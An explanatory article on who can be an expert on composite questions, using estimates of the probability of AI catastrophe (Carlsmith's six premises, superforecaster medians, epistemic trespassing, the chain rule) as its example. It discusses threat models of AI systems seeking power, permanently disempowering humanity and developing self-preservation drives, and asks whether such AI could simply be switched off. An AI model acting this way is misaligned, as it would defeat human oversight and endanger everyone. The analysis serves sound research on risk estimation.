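# Expertise on questions that span many domains, such as the probability of AI catastrophe

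## The probability of AI catastrophe as a question in many parts

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. AI researchers, company leaders and policymakers estimate the probability of such outcomes, often called P(doom), but they have no shared method for doing so and no past cases to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes each estimate as one person's judgment about several things at once: when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it is to make such systems pursue the goals their designers intend (the alignment problem), how well governments will cope, and which kinds of failure are likely.

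A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no end date. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but they varied widely, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

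The probability of AI catastrophe is hard to estimate partly because the question spans several subjects. A machine-learning researcher may know how training shapes the behaviour of an AI system. An economist knows more about whether firms will want it, a political scientist about whether rival states could agree to hold it back, and an ethicist about whether a world that machines control would have to be bad. This makes it a composite question, one whose answer depends on subquestions from several domains. A domain is the set of questions or tasks relative to which someone counts as an expert. Whether anyone can be an expert on the composite question, and not only on its parts, depends as much on what expertise is as on the facts about AI.

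### What makes someone an expert

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) defines an expert in a field as someone who has both enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Someone who has a complete set of clinical data but knows no statistics doesn't qualify, and neither does a superb statistician who has never seen the data. Experts can still be wrong. Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, despite his many mistaken views, because Newton had enough of the evidence then available and could evaluate it.

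Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that an expert must know more than other people and also meet some absolute standard, however vague. If nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject and Jones is slightly less wrong, Jones is still not an expert. So the person who best estimates the probability of AI catastrophe might not be an expert on it.

The other refinement concerns time. Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, contrasts the astronomer Ptolemy with Franz Gall, the phrenologist who inferred personality from the shape of the skull. Ptolemy was an expert in his own time, although any high-school student now knows, as he did not, that the earth goes round the sun. Gall was never an expert on personality, because nobody can competently assess it from a skull. A careful estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe could be like Ptolemy's work, competent but mistaken in places,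 or like Gall's, based on a kind of evidence that cannot answer the question.

Degrees, job titles and fame can be evidence that a person has an expert's competence, but they are not part of that competence. Goldman separates being an expert from having a reputation as one, and Grundmann points out that the reputation is neither necessary for expertise (there are unrecognised geniuses) nor sufficient (there are charlatans).

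### Conditional probability

Estimates of AI risk often proceed in steps, and the steps use conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose a traveller has to change trains. The first train runs late on 20% of days. When it does, the traveller misses the connection half the time. That 50% is a conditional probability: it describes only the days with a late first train, and on other days the chance of missing the connection might be 1%. The chance that the first train is late and the traveller misses the connection is 20% × 50%, or 10%. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given":

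P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The rule extends to longer chains. If the chance that no later train runs that night is 30% given both mishaps, the chance of being stranded in this way is 10% × 30%, or 3%.

Whoever estimates the figure for the second step has to imagine that the first train is late. It is easy to use this traveller's overall chance of missing the connection instead, about 11%, which includes days when the first train is on time. Multiplying 20% by 11% gives about 2%, when the right answer is 10%.

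### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied this arithmetic to AI while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates how likely it is that AI systems will seek power over people in ways that nobody intended and cause a catastrophe by 2070. His estimate excludes disasters in which people misuse AI, so it covers less than AI catastrophe as a whole. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. The reasons he gives for his numbers make the premises fairly easy to sort by discipline, though he did not do so himself.

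1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for those plans. This is a matter for machine learning and the economics of computing. One forecast that Carlsmith drew on takes the human brain as its yardstick, which brings in neuroscience too.
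2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Here the work falls to economists and engineers. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same jobs with no planning agent among them.
3. It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. The core of this is technical research on alignment. The words about deployment let in law and the study of organisations, since liability, regulation and public backlash all affect what a company will risk.
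4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith's reasons here are largely political. He asks whether smaller accidents will have prompted an adequate response, how many careless actors there are, and whether states can coordinate, on which he was pessimistic and pointed to climate change.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Political science and security studies bear on this, along with technical knowledge of what the systems could do. It is a long way from the fourth premise: Carlsmith equates $1 trillion of damage with about six Hurricane Katrinas.
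6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. That is mostly ethics. The answer turns partly on what the AI systems would go on to do with the world, and on whether they would be conscious.

Two years later, a second set of probabilities appeared for the same six premises. Open Philanthropy had contracted the forecasting company Good Judgment for $231,000 to have the report reviewed by superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate probability forecasts on short-term questions in many subjects. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that the forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their last changes in May 2023. The published figures are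 medians of the final forecasts.

| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecaster median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable, planning, strategically aware AI is feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Unintended power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
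| 5. It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by 2070 | about 5% (product) | 1% (direct estimate) |

Carlsmith multiplies his six figures to get his total. The product is 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 14% after four, and about 5% after all six. The superforecasters gave 1% as a direct estimate for the whole question, while the product of their medians for the individual premises is about 0.2%.

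The superforecasters gave a lower total probability than Carlsmith, but they were more pessimistic than he was on the first three premises. They thought the technology was more likely to arrive, to attract builders and to be hard to make safe. Their estimates become lower than his at the fourth premise, where the argument turns to how much damage people would let happen, and the ratio between the estimates is largest at the fifth. The sixth also accounts for a good part of the difference in the totals. Carlsmith says he was especially disinclined to defer to the superforecasters on that premise because he regards it as substantially a matter of philosophy or ethics rather than forecasting. Someone who knew everything about machine learning would be well placed to judge the premises where the two sides are closest, but would need help with the rest.

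The figures in both columns are historical. When Carlsmith wrote, his example of a large language model was GPT-3, and in May 2022 he raised his total to above 10%. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), which he wrote when he left for that AI company, gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. That statement has no 2070 deadline and does not mention the six premises, so it is not a straightforward update of the 5%.

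Even in 2021 he was unsure of the numbers. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and when he put low and high values into all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He gave the figures mainly so that people who disagreed could find out where they disagreed. That also makes them a useful running example of how an overall estimate is put together, though they are a poor guide to the level of risk today.

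The division into six is a choice, and deciding which subquestions to ask already requires some view of the whole question. Carlsmith's appendix compresses the argument into three premises (65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%). *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a closely related argument into different parts, including a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

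### Who might be expert on the whole

There are five main candidates for who counts as an expert on the whole question. The most familiar is the specialist, someone trained in one of the domains the question draws on, such as an alignment researcher. A specialist's claim to expertise on the whole question is strongest if one subquestion matters so much that the others hardly change the answer.

An integrative generalist claims to be able to combine findings from several domains to address one problem. Carlsmith is a good example. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, and at Open Philanthropy he wrote about both the computing power of the human brain and power-seeking AI. He describes the questions his team worked on there as "cross-disciplinary" and "pre-paradigmatic", which means roughly that there is no settled method for answering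 them.

One candidate is the domain-general forecaster, best known in the form of the superforecaster, who claims a skill in judging probabilities that carries over from one subject to another. Forecasting tournaments have tested that claim. Another candidate is an academic field that studies the whole question, such as existential risk studies. The last is a group whose members jointly cover the domains, although no single member does. Carlsmith's draft had readers who could have formed such a group, but they wrote separate reviews rather than a joint answer. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022) lists an academic computer scientist, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic economist among them.

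For their claim to succeed, any of the five must show two things. One is competence at the joint answer, which requires enough knowledge of the subquestions and of how the answer to one bears on the others, and the skill to turn that knowledge into a single probability. By Goldman's standard, the result must also be good, not merely better than a layperson's guess. Deep knowledge of the third premise is not enough, and neither is passing on what specialists say. Grundmann imagines a man named Max who can answer almost any question in mathematics because a friend, a world-famous mathematician, immediately tells him the answers. Max is nearly always right, but he is not a mathematician. A person who collects six numbers from six specialists is in much the same position, unless choosing, adjusting and combining those numbers takes skill.

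The other requirement is evidence that lets people without that competence recognise who has it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018) lists the usual signs of an expert: specialised education and experience, a track record, professional standing, publications or awards, and ease in talking about the subject. It adds that these signs are imperfect. They are weaker still for a composite question, because education and awards are mostly specific to one domain, and people whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe are as far apart as 1% and 70% can all talk easily about AI risk.

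A track record would be better evidence, but it is hard to get. Nobody would be left to score forecasts of human extinction if it happened, and a year without a catastrophe does little to distinguish a forecast of 5% by 2070 from one of 1%, since both make such a year very likely. The record therefore has to come from other questions, and someone has to argue that the skill carries over. Carlsmith doubted that it would for the superforecasters, whose record is less proven on long-term questions, and this was one of his reasons for moving only a little towards their numbers. He also acknowledges as a weakness that he already worries about AI risk, as do a disproportionate share of the people he discusses it with most.

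Agreement is not proof of competence, so it cannot substitute for a track record. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models the survey question on extinction and disempowerment. Their answers were much closer together than the AI researchers' answers, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published polls of experts. If so, 241 similar answers are little stronger evidence than the sources behind them.

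## What makes something a domain of expertise

A person can be an expert on the probability of AI catastrophe only if the question belongs to a domain in which expertise is possible. Chemistry and tax law are clearly domains, but what makes them domains is less obvious. Philosophers and social scientists have drawn the boundary of a domain in at least four ways, each of which leads to a different conclusion about AI catastrophe.

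### Four ways to draw the boundary

Ballantyne defines a field, his word for a domain, by a set of questions. The set can be extremely narrow, so a field need not match any university department. By this standard, AI catastrophe becomes a domain as soon as someone writes the question down, and so does the number of pigeons that will be in Trafalgar Square at noon on 1 January 2070. But defining a domain doesn't create experts on it. Nobody has the evidence and skill to be an expert on the pigeon question, and an expert on AI catastrophe would need both in every discipline that the question draws on. Ballantyne doesn't require experts to have firm answers to all of a field's questions, since some are open and experts are well placed to see which. So someone could be an expert on AI catastrophe and decline to give a probability.

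According to Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Goldman later defined an expert in a domain as someone who can help other people, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems in it that they could not solve alone. Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe is only one problem, so the domain would have to include related ones, such as which events should raise the estimate and how much a treaty would lower it. Specialists can already help with parts of these. Whether anyone can help with the probability itself is unknown, because helping means passing on true beliefs, and nobody can yet check whether beliefs about the probability are true.

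Croce rejects the helping test. He imagines Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. She can correct her neighbours' mistakes about illness, so if experts need only be better informed than the people around them, she is a medical expert there. Goldman's absolute standard avoids this result. Someone who has read one good book on AI risk is in Emma's position among friends who have read none. Grundmann adds that an expert may be a very bad teacher. In place of the helping test, Croce requires experts to be able to advance knowledge in their domain. People do advance knowledge on subquestions of AI catastrophe, but it is harder to say what progress on the overall question would look like.

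The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans tie expertise to communities of practitioners. Their central type, contributory expertise, is enough skill and tacit knowledge to take full part in an activity, according to a 2008 review of their book *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up from one another and could not fully write down. In Physics World's summary of the scheme, a reader of popular science has a little expertise and a reader of the original papers has more, but the highest level takes something like a graduate student's apprenticeship in a research community. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans return to another type, interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to do its research.

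Alignment research is a domain by the community test because it has laboratories, a shared vocabulary and junior researchers who learn on the job. Estimating the total probability of catastrophe has no comparable apprenticeship, although researchers in existential risk studies might claim to offer one. A field can also pass the test even if its central claims are false, as phrenology did, since Gall and other phrenologists had a community and plenty of shared know-how.

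The remaining approach is to test how far a skill transfers. If people who are good at one task are also good at another without further training, the two tasks plausibly belong to one domain. Ballantyne describes an experiment of this kind, first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941 with schoolboys in Cincinnati. The boys fired BB guns at a small underwater target. Because light bends at the surface, anyone who aimed at where the target appeared to be would almost certainly miss. The experimenters explained refraction to only one of two groups, then changed the target's depth. The boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit the target again.

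The two tasks in that experiment were similar, with the same gun and the same water. In 1991, the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg tested how well expertise carries over between less similar tasks. He asked professional historians and high-school seniors to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary, conflicting documents. The historians asked who each witness was and what that witness wanted people to believe, while the students relied on their own life experience. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the students. This suggests that historians' skills weaken gradually as they move further from their specialty.

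Nobody has run an equivalent transfer test for AI catastrophe, so we don't yet know whether forecasting skill transfers to it. The most similar tasks on which people have a track record are forecasts of politics and technology over months or a few years. These differ from forecasts of AI catastrophe in subject matter and time span, two of the differences that make transfer less likely.

### Trespassing on a hybridized question

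Ballantyne uses the question-based account to argue that experts are often overconfident. He calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or techniques from two or more fields. His example is the cause of the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. A question can be hybridized even if only one field works on it. Philosophers once treated free will as a purely conceptual matter, but findings from neuroscience and psychology bear on it. Likewise, the probability of AI catastrophe would be a hybridized question even if only computer scientists discussed it.

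An expert in one field can fall short on such a question in three ways:

- They lack both the evidence and the skills of another field. A machine-learning researcher who has never studied international agreements may still predict whether rival states will make one.
- They have the skills but lack the evidence, like an economist with excellent statistics who has seen no results from the training of AI systems.
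- They have the evidence but lack the skills. A programmer could download the text of every arms-control treaty and have no idea which ones lasted only because nobody wanted to break them.

Ballantyne calls passing judgment in any of these positions epistemic trespassing. His central principle is that experts who recognise that they are trespassing have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a defence. The reason is that judging without relevant evidence or skills is unreliable, though this does not show that their answer is false.

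A trespasser might reply that no one has to use every available method. Ballantyne considers a mechanic who has two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes hours. The mechanic can sensibly run only the quick test, having good reason to think it is enough. But someone who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that one field's methods are enough to answer it.

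It is not obvious what lowering one's confidence means when the answer is a probability. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and the view of Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, that the chance is effectively zero. Ballantyne's principle plausibly requires both to move away from the extremes, unless they have a defence. But it gives no direction to someone at 5%, who can only treat that number as less settled and give more weight to other people's estimates. Ballantyne leaves open how much someone should lower their confidence in any particular case.

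He then examines three defences and thinks that trespassers can rarely use any of them.

One defense of trespassing on another field is that the field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne says this about astrology. But it is easy to dismiss a field without knowing that it is worthless, and finding out may take the expertise that the trespasser lacks. A variant is that the other field's evidence could only support the trespasser's view. That is possible, but evidence in live debates usually points in several directions.

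Another defence is that the trespasser's own field settles the matter. Ballantyne asks why, if that is so, informed people are still arguing. The defence looks especially weak for a composite question. Even a proof that nobody can make powerful AI safe would leave open whether anyone will build it.

Ballantyne expects trespassers' most popular defence to be that their skills transfer. The experiments with targets and historical documents show that this can happen, but he also gives examples of skills failing to transfer. Children in Brazil who did arithmetic correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People who solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. When researchers told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26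 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

These results weaken the defence. A small change of setting can make a skill ineffective, so a good record in one field is weak evidence of competence in another, and trespassers by definition have no record in the new field. General habits of good thinking also depend on knowledge of the subject. "Consider both sides" is sound advice, but a person who does not know the literature on deterrence cannot state the other side's best case. Even when skills do transfer, the trespasser still has to learn the evidence in the new field.

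Experts who recognize that they are judging questions outside their own field have a few options. One is to learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when he studied the neuroscience of free will. Another is to address narrower questions, or to make conditional claims of the form "if the other field shows this, then that follows". Carlsmith's six premises suit this approach well, since each is conditional on the ones before it. But narrowing the question works only if the narrower question belongs to one field, and Carlsmith's third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, does not. A specialist would have to narrow the question further, and if every specialist does so, nobody answers the original question.

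Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass into other fields to answer most important questions. He proposes that an expert can gain a "right of way" through another field by working with a colleague there, who supplies evidence and criticism and tests the proposed answer. If the colleague thinks the answer sounds right, the expert's view becomes more reasonable than it was. Ballantyne also points to research on how to organise such collaboration. He admits that the trespasser can't easily tell whether the colleague represents the field, or what to do when equally qualified people there disagree. Both problems are acute for AI risk, where a researcher could find a well-qualified colleague to endorse almost any probability of catastrophe.

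### Neighbours, authority and squatters

Watson, a philosopher who also works as a clinical ethicist in hospitals, objects that Ballantyne treats domains as separate when many of them overlap or lie inside one another. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone-marrow transplant, but the haematologist in charge of the patient rejects the advice because the patient cannot get the nutrition that a transplant requires. The haematologist has overruled an expert on a matter of oncology and has done nothing wrong, because the two doctors share a framework for thinking about patients and the haematologist has a fuller picture of this one. Watson calls such experts epistemic neighbours. They have authority in each other's domains only where those domains overlap. A hospital lawyer, for example, can speak about the legal definition of brain death but not about ventilator settings.

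This seems right about hospitals, and it makes some crossings between domains in the AI debate unremarkable. Researchers who train language models and researchers who study how those models misbehave use much of the same knowledge. But a machine-learning researcher and a scholar of nuclear treaties share much less knowledge, and they have no long history of working on the same cases and learning when to trust each other. Watson accepts that the worry about trespassing grows as the connection between domains weakens, so Ballantyne's caution still applies to the parts of a composite question that are furthest apart.

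DiPaolo (2022) objects that Ballantyne's principle covers only experts who recognise that they are trespassing, when trespassing also seems wrong if the expert doesn't realise it. DiPaolo also argues that an explanation of the wrong should depend on the fact that trespassers are experts. An uncle who talks about politics at dinner may reason just as badly as a trespassing professor, but people don't find this alarming. According to DiPaolo, trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority, since people defer to the professor because of a reputation earned in another field.

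*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, reports that some worry that audiences cannot tell where a scientist's expertise ends, and so believe statements that lie beyond it. The interviewees also found it hard to say where one area of expertise stops and the next begins. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken, quoted in Satta's *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), proposes that experts should qualify what they say outside their field when listeners are likely to take it as expert testimony. For example, an AI researcher could give a probability of catastrophe and add that the political part of the estimate is a guess. This would avoid the abuse of authority, but it would not make the guess more accurate.

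Both philosophers assume that someone can say where the boundaries between fields are. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to decide. Ballantyne treats the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion, partly on the word of philosophers of religion. Smith sees no reason why the subject should belong to them, since clergy and sociologists study it too. He argues that in practice a field consists of people who accept one another as experts, and that such a group can claim authority it has not earned, which he calls squatting. His examples are string theorists, who repeatedly promised tests that did not come, and a school of macroeconomists whose members cited and promoted one another's unrealistic models.

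Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores what outsiders contribute. In one study he cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make people less reluctant to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' fields than for its own. Novelty helps when people are looking for solutions, because they can try the ideas and discard the bad ones, but it helps less with a probability estimate, which nobody can try out. Smith's question about ownership is a more serious objection in the case of AI catastrophe, because at least two communities have a claim to the subject.

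### Machine-learning researchers and safety researchers

Journalists and policymakers who want an expert on AI catastrophe tend to ask people who build AI. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, calls these the wrong experts. Most AI researchers specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and knowing how to make a system work is different from knowing how it might do harm. He compares them to an expert on cement, who need not know where a building's emergency exits should go. He adds that AI researchers' careers and stock options depend on unobstructed development.

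The argument is sound, but Yampolskiy doesn't extend it to safety researchers, who, like the people who build AI systems, are the wrong experts on some subquestions. He also compares AI safety to cancer medicine, where nobody minds ignoring the opinions of business executives and lawyers. But whether companies will deploy a dangerous system depends on competition and liability, and executives and lawyers may know more about these than safety researchers do.

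Field surveyed AI experts to find out how much they know about safety research and whether those who know more are more concerned. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Safety researchers made up 9%, which was probably only seven or eight people, judging from the published percentages and averages. Most of these safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

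Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four short texts that Field assigned at random.

| Concept | What it means | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
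| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine-learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0% |
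| Logistic regression | A standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |

Most people who qualified as AI experts knew almost nothing about three of the four safety concepts. The safety researchers were less familiar than the others with the harder machine-learning concepts. Each group lacked some of the other's knowledge, roughly as Ballantyne's account of hybridized questions predicts.

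Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety research also tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but his data give this only modest support. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. The short readings produced no significant shift in views, though a few minutes with one text is a weak test of whether exposure changes minds.

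Knowing a term is also a poor measure of whether someone has the idea. Although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of those who agreed had presumably come across the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves. The eight concepts also included nothing from economics or political science, so even a perfect score would not have shown expertise on the whole question.

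Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Agreement with the second statement averaged 3.6 out of 5 in industry, 3.3 among academics and 1.6 among the safety researchers.

The gap between 1.6 and 3.3 could mean that safety researchers have learned something the others have not, or that people who think the danger is slight seldom choose to spend a career on it. If a field selects for concern, its members' concern does not show that they are experts. Their agreement, like that of Kauk's language models, counts only to the extent that it is independent. Goldman illustrates the extreme case with a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds nothing to his credibility, however many of them there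 are. Safety researchers are not followers of a guru, but many of them read the same arguments before joining the field, and often joined because of them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much to discount safety researchers' consensus because of selection. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that scientists in every field depend heavily on one another's work, and that judging when this dependence is excessive takes detailed knowledge of the field. People who reject climate science also accuse its practitioners of groupthink. The charge of selection therefore doesn't show that safety researchers are wrong, but it does mean that other people need a reason besides their consensus to believe them.

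Oncologists also enter their profession believing in it, but they can check their beliefs against their patients' survival. Safety researchers can check some of their claims in a similar way. If one laboratory reports that a training method fails to remove a harmful behaviour, another can repeat the experiment, whatever its staff think about extinction. Safety researchers therefore have a fair claim to expertise on the technical core of Carlsmith's third premise. But the total probability of catastrophe also depends on whether governments would respond in time to a warning, and such experiments give safety researchers no special expertise on that question.

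## Why specialist answers cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a safety researcher estimates how likely it is that safe AI is very hard to build, and a political scientist estimates how likely it is that governments respond too late. Even if both do their work well, multiplying their numbers can give the wrong answer, because governments might behave differently if safe AI turned out to be hard to build.

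### The chain rule

To extend the rule for two events to a third, C, treat "A and B" as a single event:

P(A and B and C) = P(A and B) × P(C | A and B)

Then replace P(A and B) with P(A) × P(B | A):

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The same step extends the product to a fourth event, a fifth and so on. With six premises, the last factor is the probability of the sixth given the first five. This is called the chain rule. Only the first factor is unconditional, meaning that it assumes nothing about the other events. Unconditional probabilities can replace the later factors only if the events are independent, so that learning about some of them would not change the probability of the rest.

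Carlsmith's fourth premise is that power-seeking AI causes more than $1 trillion of damage. A political scientist could say how often governments have acted in time against past dangers. But the premise assumes that the three before it are true. To judge how governments would act in that case, the political scientist needs to know what the AI can do, how visible its early failures would be and how long people have had to get used to it. AI researchers can describe these things but don't know how governments would react to them, so neither discipline can answer the conditional question alone.

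Changing the order of the premises doesn't help. The chain rule works in any order, so an organiser could ask about governments first. The AI researcher would then have to say how hard safety is in a world where governments respond late and companies may therefore have spent less on it.

### How much dependence can matter

Suppose six specialists each answer a different subquestion with an unconditional probability of 0.8. If the six events are independent, the probability that all of them happen is 0.8^6, or about 0.26. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

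The probability that all six events happen is 0.8 if the same circumstances bring about all of them, so that they happen together or not at all. It cannot be higher, because all six cannot happen more often than any one of them does. It can be as low as zero, because each event fails to happen 20% of the time, and six times 20% is 120%, enough for at least one event to fail in every case. In general, the highest possible probability that all the events happen is the smallest of their individual probabilities. The lowest is the sum of those probabilities plus one, minus the number of events, or zero if that is negative.

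In practice, dependence often comes from a common cause. Imagine that the world is either "hard" or "easy", with equal probability, and that three bad events each have a probability of 0.9 in the hard world and 0.1 in the easy one. Within each world, the events are independent. A specialist who doesn't know which world we are in will correctly give each event a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the three answers gives 0.125. The right total is the average over the two worlds:

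½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = ½ × 0.729 + ½ × 0.001 = 0.365

The chain rule gives the same result with the right conditional probabilities. If the first event happens, the world is probably hard, and the probability of the second event rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If both happen, the world is almost certainly hard, and the probability of the third is 0.89. The product 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is 0.365. Multiplying the three specialists' answers gives only about a third of this true probability, even though none of them made a mistake.

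Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes how a paediatrician calculated the chance of two crib deaths in one family, the Clarks, by multiplying the chance of one, about 1 in 8,500, by itself to get 1 in 73 million. But crib deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings, so a second death is more likely after a first.

Dependence can also make the combined probability lower than the product. Suppose there is a 50% chance that safe AI is hard to build and a 50% chance that governments fail to act, but only a 30% chance that they fail to act if the problem is hard, because the difficulty alarms them. Then the probability of both is 15%, while multiplying the two 50% figures gives 25%.

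### What connects the premises about AI

Perhaps the most important common cause is the speed of AI progress. If AI systems improve quickly, researchers have less time to learn how to make them safe, and governments have less time to learn from accidents. A lead of a few months also gives a company or an AI system a larger advantage. Fast progress therefore raises the probability of several of Carlsmith's premises at once.

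Competition has a similar effect. The profits and military advantages that give people strong reasons to build powerful AI also give them reasons to deploy it before it is safe. If safety measures are expensive or reduce performance, cautious companies fall behind careless ones.

Warning signs could work in the opposite direction. An alarming accident is evidence that the technical problem is hard, but it may also prompt regulation that prevents a worse one. How much such an accident would help is disputed. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, points to the coronavirus pandemic. It cost about $10 trillion, and he expected governments still would not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replies there that if an AI system crashed the financial system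 and killed 50 million people, he could readily imagine research bans and intense international coordination.

Soares also doubts that there would be many such warnings, because he thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do $1 trillion of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was considering a higher probability of permanent disempowerment, given damage on that scale. So the damage should raise that probability because it is evidence of how capable the AI is, and lower it because of how people would react. An AI researcher can better judge the system's capability, and a political scientist the reaction, but the premise has to be given a single probability that accounts for both.

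AI may also change the institutions that have to respond. It could help governments detect and stop dangerous systems, or weaken them by flooding political debate with manipulation. Political scientists' evidence comes from governments without such AI, so even a very good account of how those governments behaved may not describe the ones that face this problem.

### When specialists share an error

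Events can depend on each other even if every specialist is perfectly informed. Specialists can also share an error, even when the events are unrelated. Before the 2016 US presidential election, polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in key states by two to six percentage points, according to Quanta Magazine (2016). Anyone who assumed that state polls err independently would have thought it very unlikely that so many would be wrong in the same direction.

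A reader's comment on the Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20* notes that an error in all the polls has the same effect on a forecast of the whole election as a correlation between the states. Likewise, the arithmetic for the hard and easy worlds is the same whether "hard" stands for a fact about AI or for a mistake that all three specialists have made.

Conditional questions can account for dependence between events, but they don't correct a shared error. If an economist and a machine-learning researcher both rely on the same mistaken forecast of computing costs, their conditional answers will be wrong too. Someone has to notice that the two answers have a common source, find people who rely on other evidence, and allow for a wider range of overall estimates. This is difficult for someone who knows only one field, because the common source may appear under a different name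 in each.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics of Carlsmith's method think multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give totals that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Yudkowsky recounts in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that by the following spring, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures for the last two stages.

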